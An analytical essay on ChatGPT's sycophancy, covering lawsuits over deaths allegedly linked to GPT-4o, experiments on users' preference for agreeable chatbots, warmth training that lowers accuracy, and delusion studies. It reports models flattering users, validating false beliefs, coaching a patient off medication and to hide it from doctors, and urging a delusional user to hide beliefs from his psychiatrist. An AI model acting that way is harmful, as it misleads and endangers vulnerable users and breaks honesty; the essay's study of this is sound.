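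OpenAI lost another procedural argument on 13 April, when federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out the suit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that the suit should be dismissed because the mother's estate was already suing over the same events in state court. In a passage quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg explained that whether the model had encouraged harm to another person is a separate question from whether it had encouraged self-harm. He did not decide either question.

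Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private lawsuits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the coordinated group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death during three months of conversations about philosophy, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). He died more than two months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, so a newer model must have written at least the later replies, and if his parents are right, retiring GPT-4o did not end the danger.

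### The eight state lawsuits

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state. They had coordinated the lawsuits, which contain long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

Sycophancy is only one part of these cases. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Other claims concern children's data, unsafe medical advice and autonomous agents that attacked other companies' computers.

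To show that OpenAI deceived consumers, a state might not have to prove, as the families do, that a particular reply caused a death. It would mainly need to show that what the company promised didn't match what it knew. OpenAI's public admissions about the April 2025 update could matter more in such a case than in the Raines' case, since they show what the company knew about sycophancy and when.

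The eight states want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That order would address far more than anything GPT-4o did. Florida asked its court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was committed to working with the states on rules for the whole industry.

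### Bowen Wan and the last weeks of GPT-4o

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman over her death. She had epilepsy and feared that her medicine was affecting her speech in job interviews. When she asked in January about reducing the dose, ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes*. Her parents allege that GPT-4o then gave her a plan to stop the medicine within about 25 days, advised her to hide this from her doctors, and praised her for refusing a blood test.

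The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. ChatGPT reassured her in some replies. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner ruled the cause sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which does not establish that ChatGPT's advice caused her death. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that the model was an older one, no longer available, and that newer models were better at recognizing urgent situations. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the case was first reported.

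If the allegations are accurate, this is a clear case of harmful validation, because Wan wanted to hear that her plan was safe and the chatbot told her so. The exchange would not have looked absurd enough for people to joke about it on X.

Her parents' lawyers base part of their argument on OpenAI's Model Spec. Users can't override its ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers write in the complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

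The comparison is effective, but a rule against all advice on medicines would also block harmless questions. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and many of them may only want to know whether to take a pill with food. A narrower rule would still allow most of these questions. OpenAI could forbid the model to plan a patient's withdrawal from a prescribed drug or to help her deceive her doctor, even if she asks.

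Wan died two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement and a day before the retirement took effect. The campaigners thought the notice period was far too short, but it also gave people more time to use a model that may have been harming them. Nobody can know whether a newer model would have changed what happened to Wan. But OpenAI could have sent medical questions to other models during the notice period, as it was already doing with emotional messages, without removing GPT-4o any sooner.

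### Days for ridicule, months for a lawsuit

In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update three days after it finished releasing it. In August, it took about a day to promise to bring back GPT-4o. The lawsuits have moved far more slowly. The Raines sued four months after their son's death, and the Habibs almost six months after theirs. Wan's parents sued more than eight months after she died, when the Raines had already been in court for more than a year.

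The ordinary pace of courts explains part of the delay, but the harm was also harder to detect than a ridiculous compliment, which anyone can judge from a screenshot. The conversations in the lawsuits took place in private over weeks or months, and relatives often learned what was in them only after a death.

The users might not have complained. Wan's parents say she sent ChatGPT 10,761 messages in September 2025, or about 360 a day, so she evidently valued it. Someone in her position could have given a thumbs-up to the reply that reassured her. In an A/B test, her daily use would have counted as a sign of high satisfaction.

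Filing a lawsuit can bring changes long before a court could order them, because it is also a public accusation. OpenAI announced its plan to send distressed users to a reasoning model soon after the Raines sued.

OpenAI quickly withdrew its April 2025 update after people ridiculed it, but this removed only the problems they had noticed. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the update, so it can't have played a part in his death. The company went back to the version from late March, which had been ChatGPT's default on the day he died.

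## What experiments show about users' taste for agreement

Bowen Wan's hundreds of messages a day and the petitions to save GPT-4o both suggest that people value a chatbot that agrees with them, but neither proves it. Users chose how much to talk to ChatGPT, and they may have returned for its knowledge, speed or jokes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who talks to an agreeable chatbot. Other researchers have trained models to be warmer and checked what else changed.

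### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often eleven models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 everyday requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

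That figure seems to be the average of three numbers: a gap of 48 percentage points on the everyday questions, and endorsement rates of 51 percent on the Reddit posts and 47 percent on the harmful acts. If so, the models endorsed about 87 percent of the actions in the everyday questions, compared with 39 percent for humans. The figure can't be a ratio, because the researchers picked Reddit posts that humans had not endorsed, which made the human rate for those posts zero.

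These rates also leave out answers that took no clear position. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 everyday questions, so it openly endorsed the user in roughly a quarter of all cases. But the researchers found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, so the remaining answers may also have done harm.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed them and GPT-4o had taken their side. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or challenged them. The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeing reply compared with a critical one, in points on a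 seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, labeled AI or human (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
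| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People had a modest preference for the agreeable chatbot. The confidence interval for the live chat implies that people's intentions to return varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A random person from the agreeable group would therefore be keener to return than a random person from the critical group about 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. The preference was about as strong in the most lopsided dataset that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied.

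The chatbot's replies affected how participants saw the conflict more than how they saw the chatbot. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeing one. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason.

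The advice moved participants' judgment equally whether they thought it came from a human or an AI, though they trusted the supposed human more. A warning that the advice comes from a machine would therefore probably do little good. Participants often called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser was objective were swayed the most.

The experiments have two important limits. They had no neutral group, so they measure only the difference between an approving chatbot and a disapproving one, and can't show how much of it comes from approval making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right about their conflict, in which case their reluctance to apologize was reasonable and the critical chatbot was the one that misled them.

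Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in conversations about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and left them overconfident. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, the chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average, and people enjoyed the conversations because they felt validated. Rathje and colleagues describe people's "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI. The work had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it.

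### When flattery puts people off

The people who mocked ChatGPT in April 2025 noticed its sycophancy. They may have been objecting to the compliments, which anyone can see, and might not have noticed agreement without compliments.

Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested the effects of compliments and agreement with 224 people. The chatbot either complimented users or kept a neutral tone, and it either shifted its position toward theirs or kept its own. Shifting position made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot.

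Suppose the dog groomer asks a chatbot whether to lease or buy her van, and when it says leasing is safer, she replies that she would rather buy. A chatbot that answers "What a brilliant instinct, buying is perfect for you!" has plainly given in to her, while one that answers "Given your mileage, buying is the better choice" seems to have thought about it. Both have dropped their advice because she didn't like it, but only the flattering answer gives her a reason to be suspicious. Sun warns that agreeing in a neutral tone could lead users to trust a model more than its abilities justify.

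This experiment had about 56 people in each of its four groups, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about half a standard deviation or more. It needs repeating on a larger scale, and one of Cheng's experiments comes close to doing that. Half of its 804 participants read replies in a warm, human-like tone, and half read replies in a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points less in one tone than in the other. The neutral tone was probably the baseline in the analysis. If so, agreement raised trust by 0.61 points when the reply was neutral and by almost nothing when it was warm.

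This fits Sun's result only loosely, because the confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero and a warm tone is not the same as a compliment. Participants may have been a little warier of the flattering model when its tone was warm, but tone made no clear difference to whether they wanted to come back or how right they felt.

People also trust a chatbot less when they can catch it agreeing with something false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose model went along with factual errors relied on it only 58 percent of the time and said they trusted it less at the end than at the start. Trust rose in the comparison group. The errors concerned checkable facts, unlike the quarrels in which Cheng's participants rewarded agreement.

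These studies suggest that people react badly to sycophancy when a gushing compliment or an obvious mistake makes them notice it, and react well when they don't notice it. The evidence for the second effect is much stronger than the evidence for the first, which comes mainly from two small studies. If this pattern is right, a company that trained its chatbot on users' reactions could end up with one that compliments users less but agrees with them just as much. Mowshowitz feared something similar when OpenAI began training GPT-5 against measurable sycophancy.

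### Training a model to be warmer

Whether OpenAI could make GPT-4o warm without making it flatter users depends partly on how training a model to be friendly changes it internally.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a 2026 paper in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how training for warmth affects five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained the models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

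The warm versions made more mistakes in all four areas. The table shows how many percentage points warm training added to the error rate, depending on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warm training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
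| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model tells him it is a sphere, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels down and agrees with him. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study gives a subtler example. Most models will say that coughing can't stop a heart attack, but a warm one called the idea "an interesting response".

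The increases of 10 to 30 points mentioned in the abstract presumably come from the worst combinations of model and question, since the average increase for plain questions was 7.4. Warm training raised the error rate by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by about 7 points when the user stated no belief. Most of the increase was therefore a general loss of accuracy, and only about 4 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user.

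Any retraining might have made the models worse, so the researchers also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style: direct, concise and without emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This is good evidence that the warm style, or something that came with it, caused the extra errors. The warm models also wrote about 16 percent less, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

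The damage was hard to see in ordinary tests. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard exams of knowledge and mathematics, and all five still refused harmful requests. OpenAI's offline evaluations of HH, the April update, had looked good too.

Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three of the models to be warm, without retraining them. The effects were weaker and less consistent, but one model still lost up to 14 points of accuracy when users stated false beliefs. ChatGPT's personality presets also work through instructions, so the Friendly preset might reduce accuracy too, though by less than retraining does.

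### Does warmth have to bring agreement?

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. One possible explanation, they say, is that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model trained on human writing learns both habits together. If so, training on different examples might separate the two. The researchers suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

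The researchers' training examples may have made the link stronger than it needs to be. The researchers defined a warm style as one with more empathy, more informality, more words like "we", and more "validating language". GPT-4o was supposed to keep the facts unchanged when it rewrote the replies, and a check of 50 of them compared the two versions. But the models were trained on thousands of examples in which being warm meant validating the user, and hardly any in which it meant telling a sad person that he was mistaken. The experiment shows what happens when a developer trains for warmth and validation together, as many developers probably do.

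Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a different side effect of warm training: it makes a model easier to talk into producing harmful material. They rewrote the users' messages in the training examples so that the users were disagreeable, and paired them with replies that stayed warm while calming things down. This reduced the problem in three experiments on four models. The result doesn't directly concern sycophancy, but it suggests that at least part of the harm from warm training comes from the choice of examples.

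The clearest counterexample comes from *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), which compared how five already released models responded to a user with delusions. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, rating warmth and flattery separately from dangerous behavior such as accepting a delusion as true. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two safest models, received the study's highest warmth score, 2.80, at the end of a long conversation. GPT-4o was among the three most dangerous models and had the lowest average warmth, 1.77.

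One warm and safe model shows that warmth doesn't have to bring agreement, but not that warmth and safety are easy to combine. Unlike the Oxford team, Anthropic could train for both qualities at once and test for encouragement of delusions before release, and it did so. A small company that fine-tunes a model to sound friendly is more likely to get the Oxford team's result in Nature, where warmth came with more agreement.

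Nicholls and colleagues also noticed that Claude disagreed with the user warmly. Its replies presented the relationship that had built up between them as a reason to be honest, and pleaded with him to call someone. GPT-5.2 Instant, the other safe model, gave numbered lists and long replies that could feel like a manual. Many Keep4o users had complained of something similar.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in the same conversation

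The researchers, from the City University of New York and King's College London, studied how a long conversation affects a model. One of them spent 116 turns in ChatGPT playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. In December 2025 they gave the transcript to each of the five models as if it were the model's own conversation, then added a new message from Lee. In twelve cases they also sent the same message both after only the first 50 turns and with no earlier conversation.

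| | No earlier conversation | After 50 turns | After 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, risk | 0.33 | 0.04 | about 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, safety | 1.71 | 2.71 | about 2.6 |

Both scales run from 0 to 3, and the approximate figures are derived from the paper's averages. As the conversation got longer, GPT-4o's responses became more dangerous, while GPT-5.2's became safer. After 50 turns, GPT-4o encouraged Lee to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. When he asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted one telling them he was not okay and needed support.

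GPT-5.2's responses were weakest at the start of a conversation. Without earlier messages for context, it tended to treat a delusion as philosophy or metaphor, and it once offered Lee perceptual tests that might have drawn him further into his delusion. A test that used only opening messages would have underestimated both GPT-4o's danger and GPT-5.2's safety.

The transcript came from GPT-5 Instant, which talked with the researcher for 116 turns in September 2025, a month after OpenAI launched it as less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Over the conversation it took the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researcher deliberately steered it there, so the transcript is little evidence of how often this happens. But it shows that a model can flatter much less on average and still go along with a determined user's delusion.

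This comparison used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which was less flattering than the later versions that people fought to keep. That makes its dangerous replies more striking, but its low warmth score isn't evidence of whether those users were right to find the later versions warm. The researchers also collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and length. However, repeating two of the cases gave largely consistent results, and the gap between the two models is far too wide to be due to chance differences in wording.

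They tested the models through the API, however, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit on Princeton University's website, suggests that this matters. It examined 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some through the API and some in ChatGPT, and found large differences between the API and ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. The sample is small, but the result independently supports OpenAI's claim of progress and comes from the product people actually use.

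GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but that did not make it safe. Psychologists from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK tested the free version of ChatGPT in late 2025 and found that GPT-5 gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice to people with signs of mental illness, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025), which cited the Guardian.

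### ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI replaced its models several times in the following year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a family of three models in July, with Sol as the most capable. On 6 August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated Sol and free users another new default model, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

The independent evidence on these models is limited but favorable. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, Digital Trends reported in October, citing the Wall Street Journal. The finding doesn't necessarily apply to the model free users get. The name Sol also covers two models, because OpenAI kept the July version in its coding and work products.

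OpenAI's own figures are more precise but harder to check. The company says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model. If the test is sound, that cut the failure rate from 14 percent to about 1 percent, a large improvement. Still, if each reply had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the rules, about 18 percent of 20-reply conversations and 63 percent of 100-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but those conversations would contain more of them.

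The 99 percent figure also concerns self-harm, where OpenAI has clear rules about what a model should say, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would tell Cheng's participants that they owed someone an apology. OpenAI says a new benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress as well. Such conversations are closer to the problem, because far more people ask a chatbot about a quarrel than about a simulated universe.

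### One conversation or many months

None of these experiments followed real people through a long relationship with a chatbot that agreed with them. Participants in Cheng's live experiment had eight turns of conversation, while GPT-4o's most devoted users had talked to it for a year or more. Nicholls and colleagues studied a long conversation, but a researcher played the user, so they could measure only its effect on the models.

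The effects of a single session might grow with repetition. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can become sure of a false idea if a sycophantic chatbot keeps confirming it. In a simplified version, a woman might give her theory about the stock market a 10 percent chance of being right and assume that the chatbot confirms true ideas twice as often as false ones. Each confirmation doubles her odds that the theory is right. One raises her estimate to 18 percent, five to 78 percent and ten to 99 percent. But the chatbot confirms everything, so she has learned nothing about whether her theory is right. An experiment that ended after the first confirmation would have recorded a change of 8 percentage points.

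The effects might also fade. People may tire of agreement, as Piper suspected they tire of flattery, or discover that the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite idea too. Friends and events can correct a false belief between sessions. The people who stay for a year are the ones who liked what they got, so surveying long-term users can't settle whether the effects fade.

A further weakness is that Cheng's participants only said they were more likely to return to the agreeing chatbot, and nobody checked whether they would. The reported A/B test of HH did measure whether users came back, and its result was similar, but OpenAI never published it.

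A better experiment would randomly assign consenting users to more or less agreeable versions of the same chatbot for six months. It would track their use, their confidence in beliefs that can be checked and, with permission, any changes that people close to them reported. A company could compare its current default with a less agreeable version, which would leave no participant worse off than an ordinary customer. Giving anyone a more sycophantic version than they already had would be hard to justify.

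## Whether user pressure works as a check on the company

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence of how users respond over months is what they did after OpenAI changed ChatGPT. By the broadest measures, they kept using it, and more of them paid for it.

### Users and revenue before and after

IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, collects the user numbers OpenAI has disclosed. The 2025 figure for paying users is a press estimate, and the later figures include business customers.

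| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | – | Four weeks before the flattering update |
| July 2025 | About 700 million | About 35 million | Just before GPT-5 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | – | Two months after GPT-4o's return |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | Over 59 million | GPT-4o's retirement |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1 billion | – | Six months after the retirement |
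| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion | – | – |
| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Over 100 million | – |

Growth slowed after GPT-5 came out. ChatGPT had been gaining roughly 50 million weekly users a month, and this fell to about 33 million a month by October and about 17 million a month between February and August 2026. But it then gained some 200 million in two months, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The fastest growth in the table therefore came half a year after GPT-4o was removed. These rates are rough because OpenAI announces round numbers at irregular intervals. It gave the same figure, 500 million, at the end of March 2025 and in its post of 29 April, so the series couldn't show a loss that lasted only a few weeks.

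SiliconANGLE's figure of 5 million subscribers in August 2025 was evidently far too low, since OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers by February 2026. The 114,000 to 800,000 people who still used GPT-4o each day were equivalent to 0.2 to 1.6 percent of that number.

Revenue grew even faster than the number of users, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That implies about $3.4 billion in the quarter when OpenAI launched GPT-5. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that annualized revenue had then been flat for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. The stall came at least seven months after GPT-4o's retirement,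 so the retirement is an unlikely cause.

### What growth could hide

Neither backlash visibly reduced these totals, but the totals would hide a fairly large loss. Between July and October 2025, ChatGPT gained about 1.1 million weekly users a day on average. If a million people had left on 8 August, ordinary growth would have replaced them by the next day. Revenue is also a poor measure of consumer sentiment. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, and one large contract for coding tools can make up for thousands of cancelled $20 plans.

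The closest thing to a visible loss is a drop in the time people spent in the app. Apptopia, which estimates app use from a panel of more than 15 million people, found that the number of daily ChatGPT users stopped growing in early September 2025. Grant reports in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* that those who stayed also opened the app less often. Apptopia estimates that average time per day in the United States fell from 28 minutes on 30 July to 20.5 minutes in the autumn, and from 31 to 18 minutes among Gen Z users.

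The TechCrunch article *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* names the less flattering models as one possible cause of the drop in minutes spent in the app. The timing fits only loosely, since the peak came eight days before GPT-5's launch and daily users kept growing for about a month afterward. Measuring from the single best day also exaggerates the drop. The same article reports that fewer people were abandoning the app, which one would not expect if GPT-5 had driven them away. A drop in minutes is also not necessarily bad for users, because more direct answers take less time to read. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) later reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time, although OpenAI chose that measure itself.

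Rivals grew faster than ChatGPT. Between August and November 2025, Google's Gemini added 30 percent to its monthly users while ChatGPT added about 6 percent, according to Sensor Tower estimates in ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*. Gemini had a popular new image generator that autumn, so the gap is weak evidence of how users responded to either chatbot's personality. By mid-2026, ChatGPT's app had grown 62 percent in a year and Anthropic's Claude app about 640 percent, according to Báo Gia Lai's *ChatGPT sắp tròn 4 năm ra mắt, Claude tăng tốc cạnh tranh* (2026). But Claude started from such a small base that ChatGPT still added roughly eight times as many people.

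OpenAI's count of weekly users may still include some of the people who left. Fortune (2026) reported that one in five users of AI apps now uses several. Someone who moves her late-night conversations to Claude but still asks ChatGPT for recipes each week remains in the count, even though she has moved the conversations that would matter most here.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Lai applies this distinction to the Keep4o campaign. Studies of earlier campaigns, such as Reddit's blackouts, suggest that users protest more when a company decides alone, gives them few ways to be heard and is hard to leave. GPT-4o's most attached users had little chance of exit, because many depended on ChatGPT for work or study and no rival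 could offer the companion they had lost.

Protesting users could have power over OpenAI in August 2025 even if they couldn't leave, because the company didn't know how many would cancel, and a small risk of a large loss can be enough to change a decision. Suppose that 35 million subscribers pay $20 a month, or $8.4 billion a year, and that keeping GPT-4o in the menu costs $40 million a year. If 0.3 percent of subscribers cancel over the model's removal, the company loses about $25 million a year. If 5 percent cancel, it loses $420 million. If the company gives the larger loss a 10 percent chance and otherwise expects the smaller one, its expected loss is about $65 million, which is more than the cost of keeping the model, so it should bring the model back.

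Six months later, the company can see how many people use GPT-4o and rule out the larger loss. The expected loss is then $25 million, less than the cost of keeping the model, and the same campaign fails. Apart from the subscriber count, these figures are invented. But they show how a small group could win in August and lose in February, even if nobody left or cared any less, because complaints have the most force while a company can't tell how many people share them.

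Lai calls the underlying problem "platform-bound companionship" and suggests that companies offer archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry a relationship over to a new one. These options would spare people some grief, but they would not make a harmful relationship safer. They would also give the company a better count of how many users are attached, because it is easier to measure how many people use an archive than how many agree with a hashtag.

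### Do complaints lead to a sound middle?

An optimist could argue that the two reversals show user pressure working. On this view, users object when ChatGPT's manner strays too far in either direction, OpenAI corrects it, and the manner that people eventually stop objecting to is a good one. OpenAI came close to this view in April 2025, when it thanked everyone who had spoken up, saying they had helped it build better tools. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior.

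The events fit most of this account. Users noticed both extremes, and by November OpenAI had a model that was warmer than the first GPT-5 and, on OpenAI's own tests, much less likely than the August version to encourage dependence. The account is weakest in its last step, which assumes that a model is good if users aren't complaining about it. The March version that OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic, but no comparable wave of ridicule followed because the fault was less obvious.

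### Do users punish safety?

On the pessimistic reading, people prefer answers that take their side. Making a model safer removes some of those answers, so people use it less or demand the old one back, and a company that depends on usage gives in. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes Kashmir Hill's summary that OpenAI has made the chatbot safer, "but that comes with a tradeoff: less usage". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* likewise argues that the chatbot's empathetic manner makes it popular, but also risky for unstable people.

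There is evidence for each step of the argument. Experiments have found a modest preference for agreement, trial users reportedly returned more often to HH, and the "Code Orange" memo linked a safer chatbot to weaker appeal. But a modest preference for agreement need not decide which product people use, since they may care much more about accuracy. Users forced OpenAI to withdraw the more flattering model in April, and weekly users rose by about 70 percent after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. A defender of the argument can reply that ChatGPT also improved in other ways and might have grown even faster with GPT-4o's manner.

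The August protest is weaker evidence than it looks that user pressure works as a check on the company, because users also complained about the broken router and, as Goldman reported, about losing control over which model they got.

### Do users just hate change?

Newton, in Platformer, drew a different lesson. People who worked on Google Docs had told him that the team released only about one new feature a year because "users hate change". On this view, people build habits around a product, and any change makes some of those habits useless, even if the new version is better. They forgive a change if they can refuse it and punish it otherwise, whether it makes the chatbot warmer or colder.

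Rahimzadeh and colleagues found something close to this on Reddit, where people who complained about removed features after GPT-5's launch often also complained about a "forced upgrade". They recommend that companies keep established models available during a transition. They also found that new models don't usually annoy people. On average, an OpenAI release raised the share of positive posts by 0.9 points and lowered the negative share by 0.5 points, and the negative share fell by 10.5 points after Anthropic released Claude 4. These findings don't refute Newton, because a company can release a new model and keep the old one available, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 came out.

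The April episode fits his explanation less well. People mocked ChatGPT's praise of their business ideas and intelligence, and hardly anyone would have objected to a sudden improvement. Some had also been complaining about the praise since the start of the year, when they had already had months to get used to it.

### Did different people complain?

It is also possible that nobody was inconsistent. If some users want a warm chatbot and others a cool one, each group will speak up when the default moves away from what it prefers and keep quiet otherwise. Jang, of OpenAI, described two such groups in April 2025, and OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference".

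This is the simplest of the four readings, but nobody has checked its central claim. A researcher could check it by looking up what the 381 accounts in Lai's sample posted about ChatGPT in April. If many of the same people mocked the flattery and then campaigned for GPT-4o, two groups with fixed tastes can't explain both reactions. Tastes may not be fixed anyway. One Keep4o user disliked GPT-5 when it came out but missed it after GPT-5.1 replaced it.

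### A default that can't please everyone

A made-up example shows how differences in taste could help explain both protests. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10, and 5 percent of users want a 9, 90 percent want a 5, and 5 percent want a 2. Users complain if the default is more than 3 points from what they want. Those who want a 9 complain about any default below 6, and those who want a 2 complain about any default above 5. No default satisfies both groups, so some users always complain.

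| Default warmth | Who complains | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those who want 5 or 9 | 95% |
| 2 to 5 | Those who want 9 | 5% |
| 5.5 | Those who want 2 or 9 | 10% |
| 6 to 8 | Those who want 2 | 5% |
| 9 | Those who want 2 or 5 | 95% |

If the company moves the default from 7 to 5, complaints that ChatGPT gushes give way to complaints that it is cold, although nobody has changed their mind. The company also learns very little about the majority from complaints. They are as common at 8 as at 5, the setting 90 percent of users want. They double at 5.5, so a company that only counted complaints would abandon that compromise, although it is half a point from the majority's ideal.

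The argument for ChatGPT's personality presets is that a menu with settings at 2, 5 and 9 would end the complaints, but that doesn't show that a 9 is good for the people who choose it.

### Why did the trial users like the update?

In this simple form, the example can't explain the A/B test of April 2025. If the March version was a 7 and HH was an 8, HH would have been further from what 95 percent of users wanted, and only those who wanted a 9 should have preferred it. But in the trial, users reportedly preferred HH and came back to it more often.

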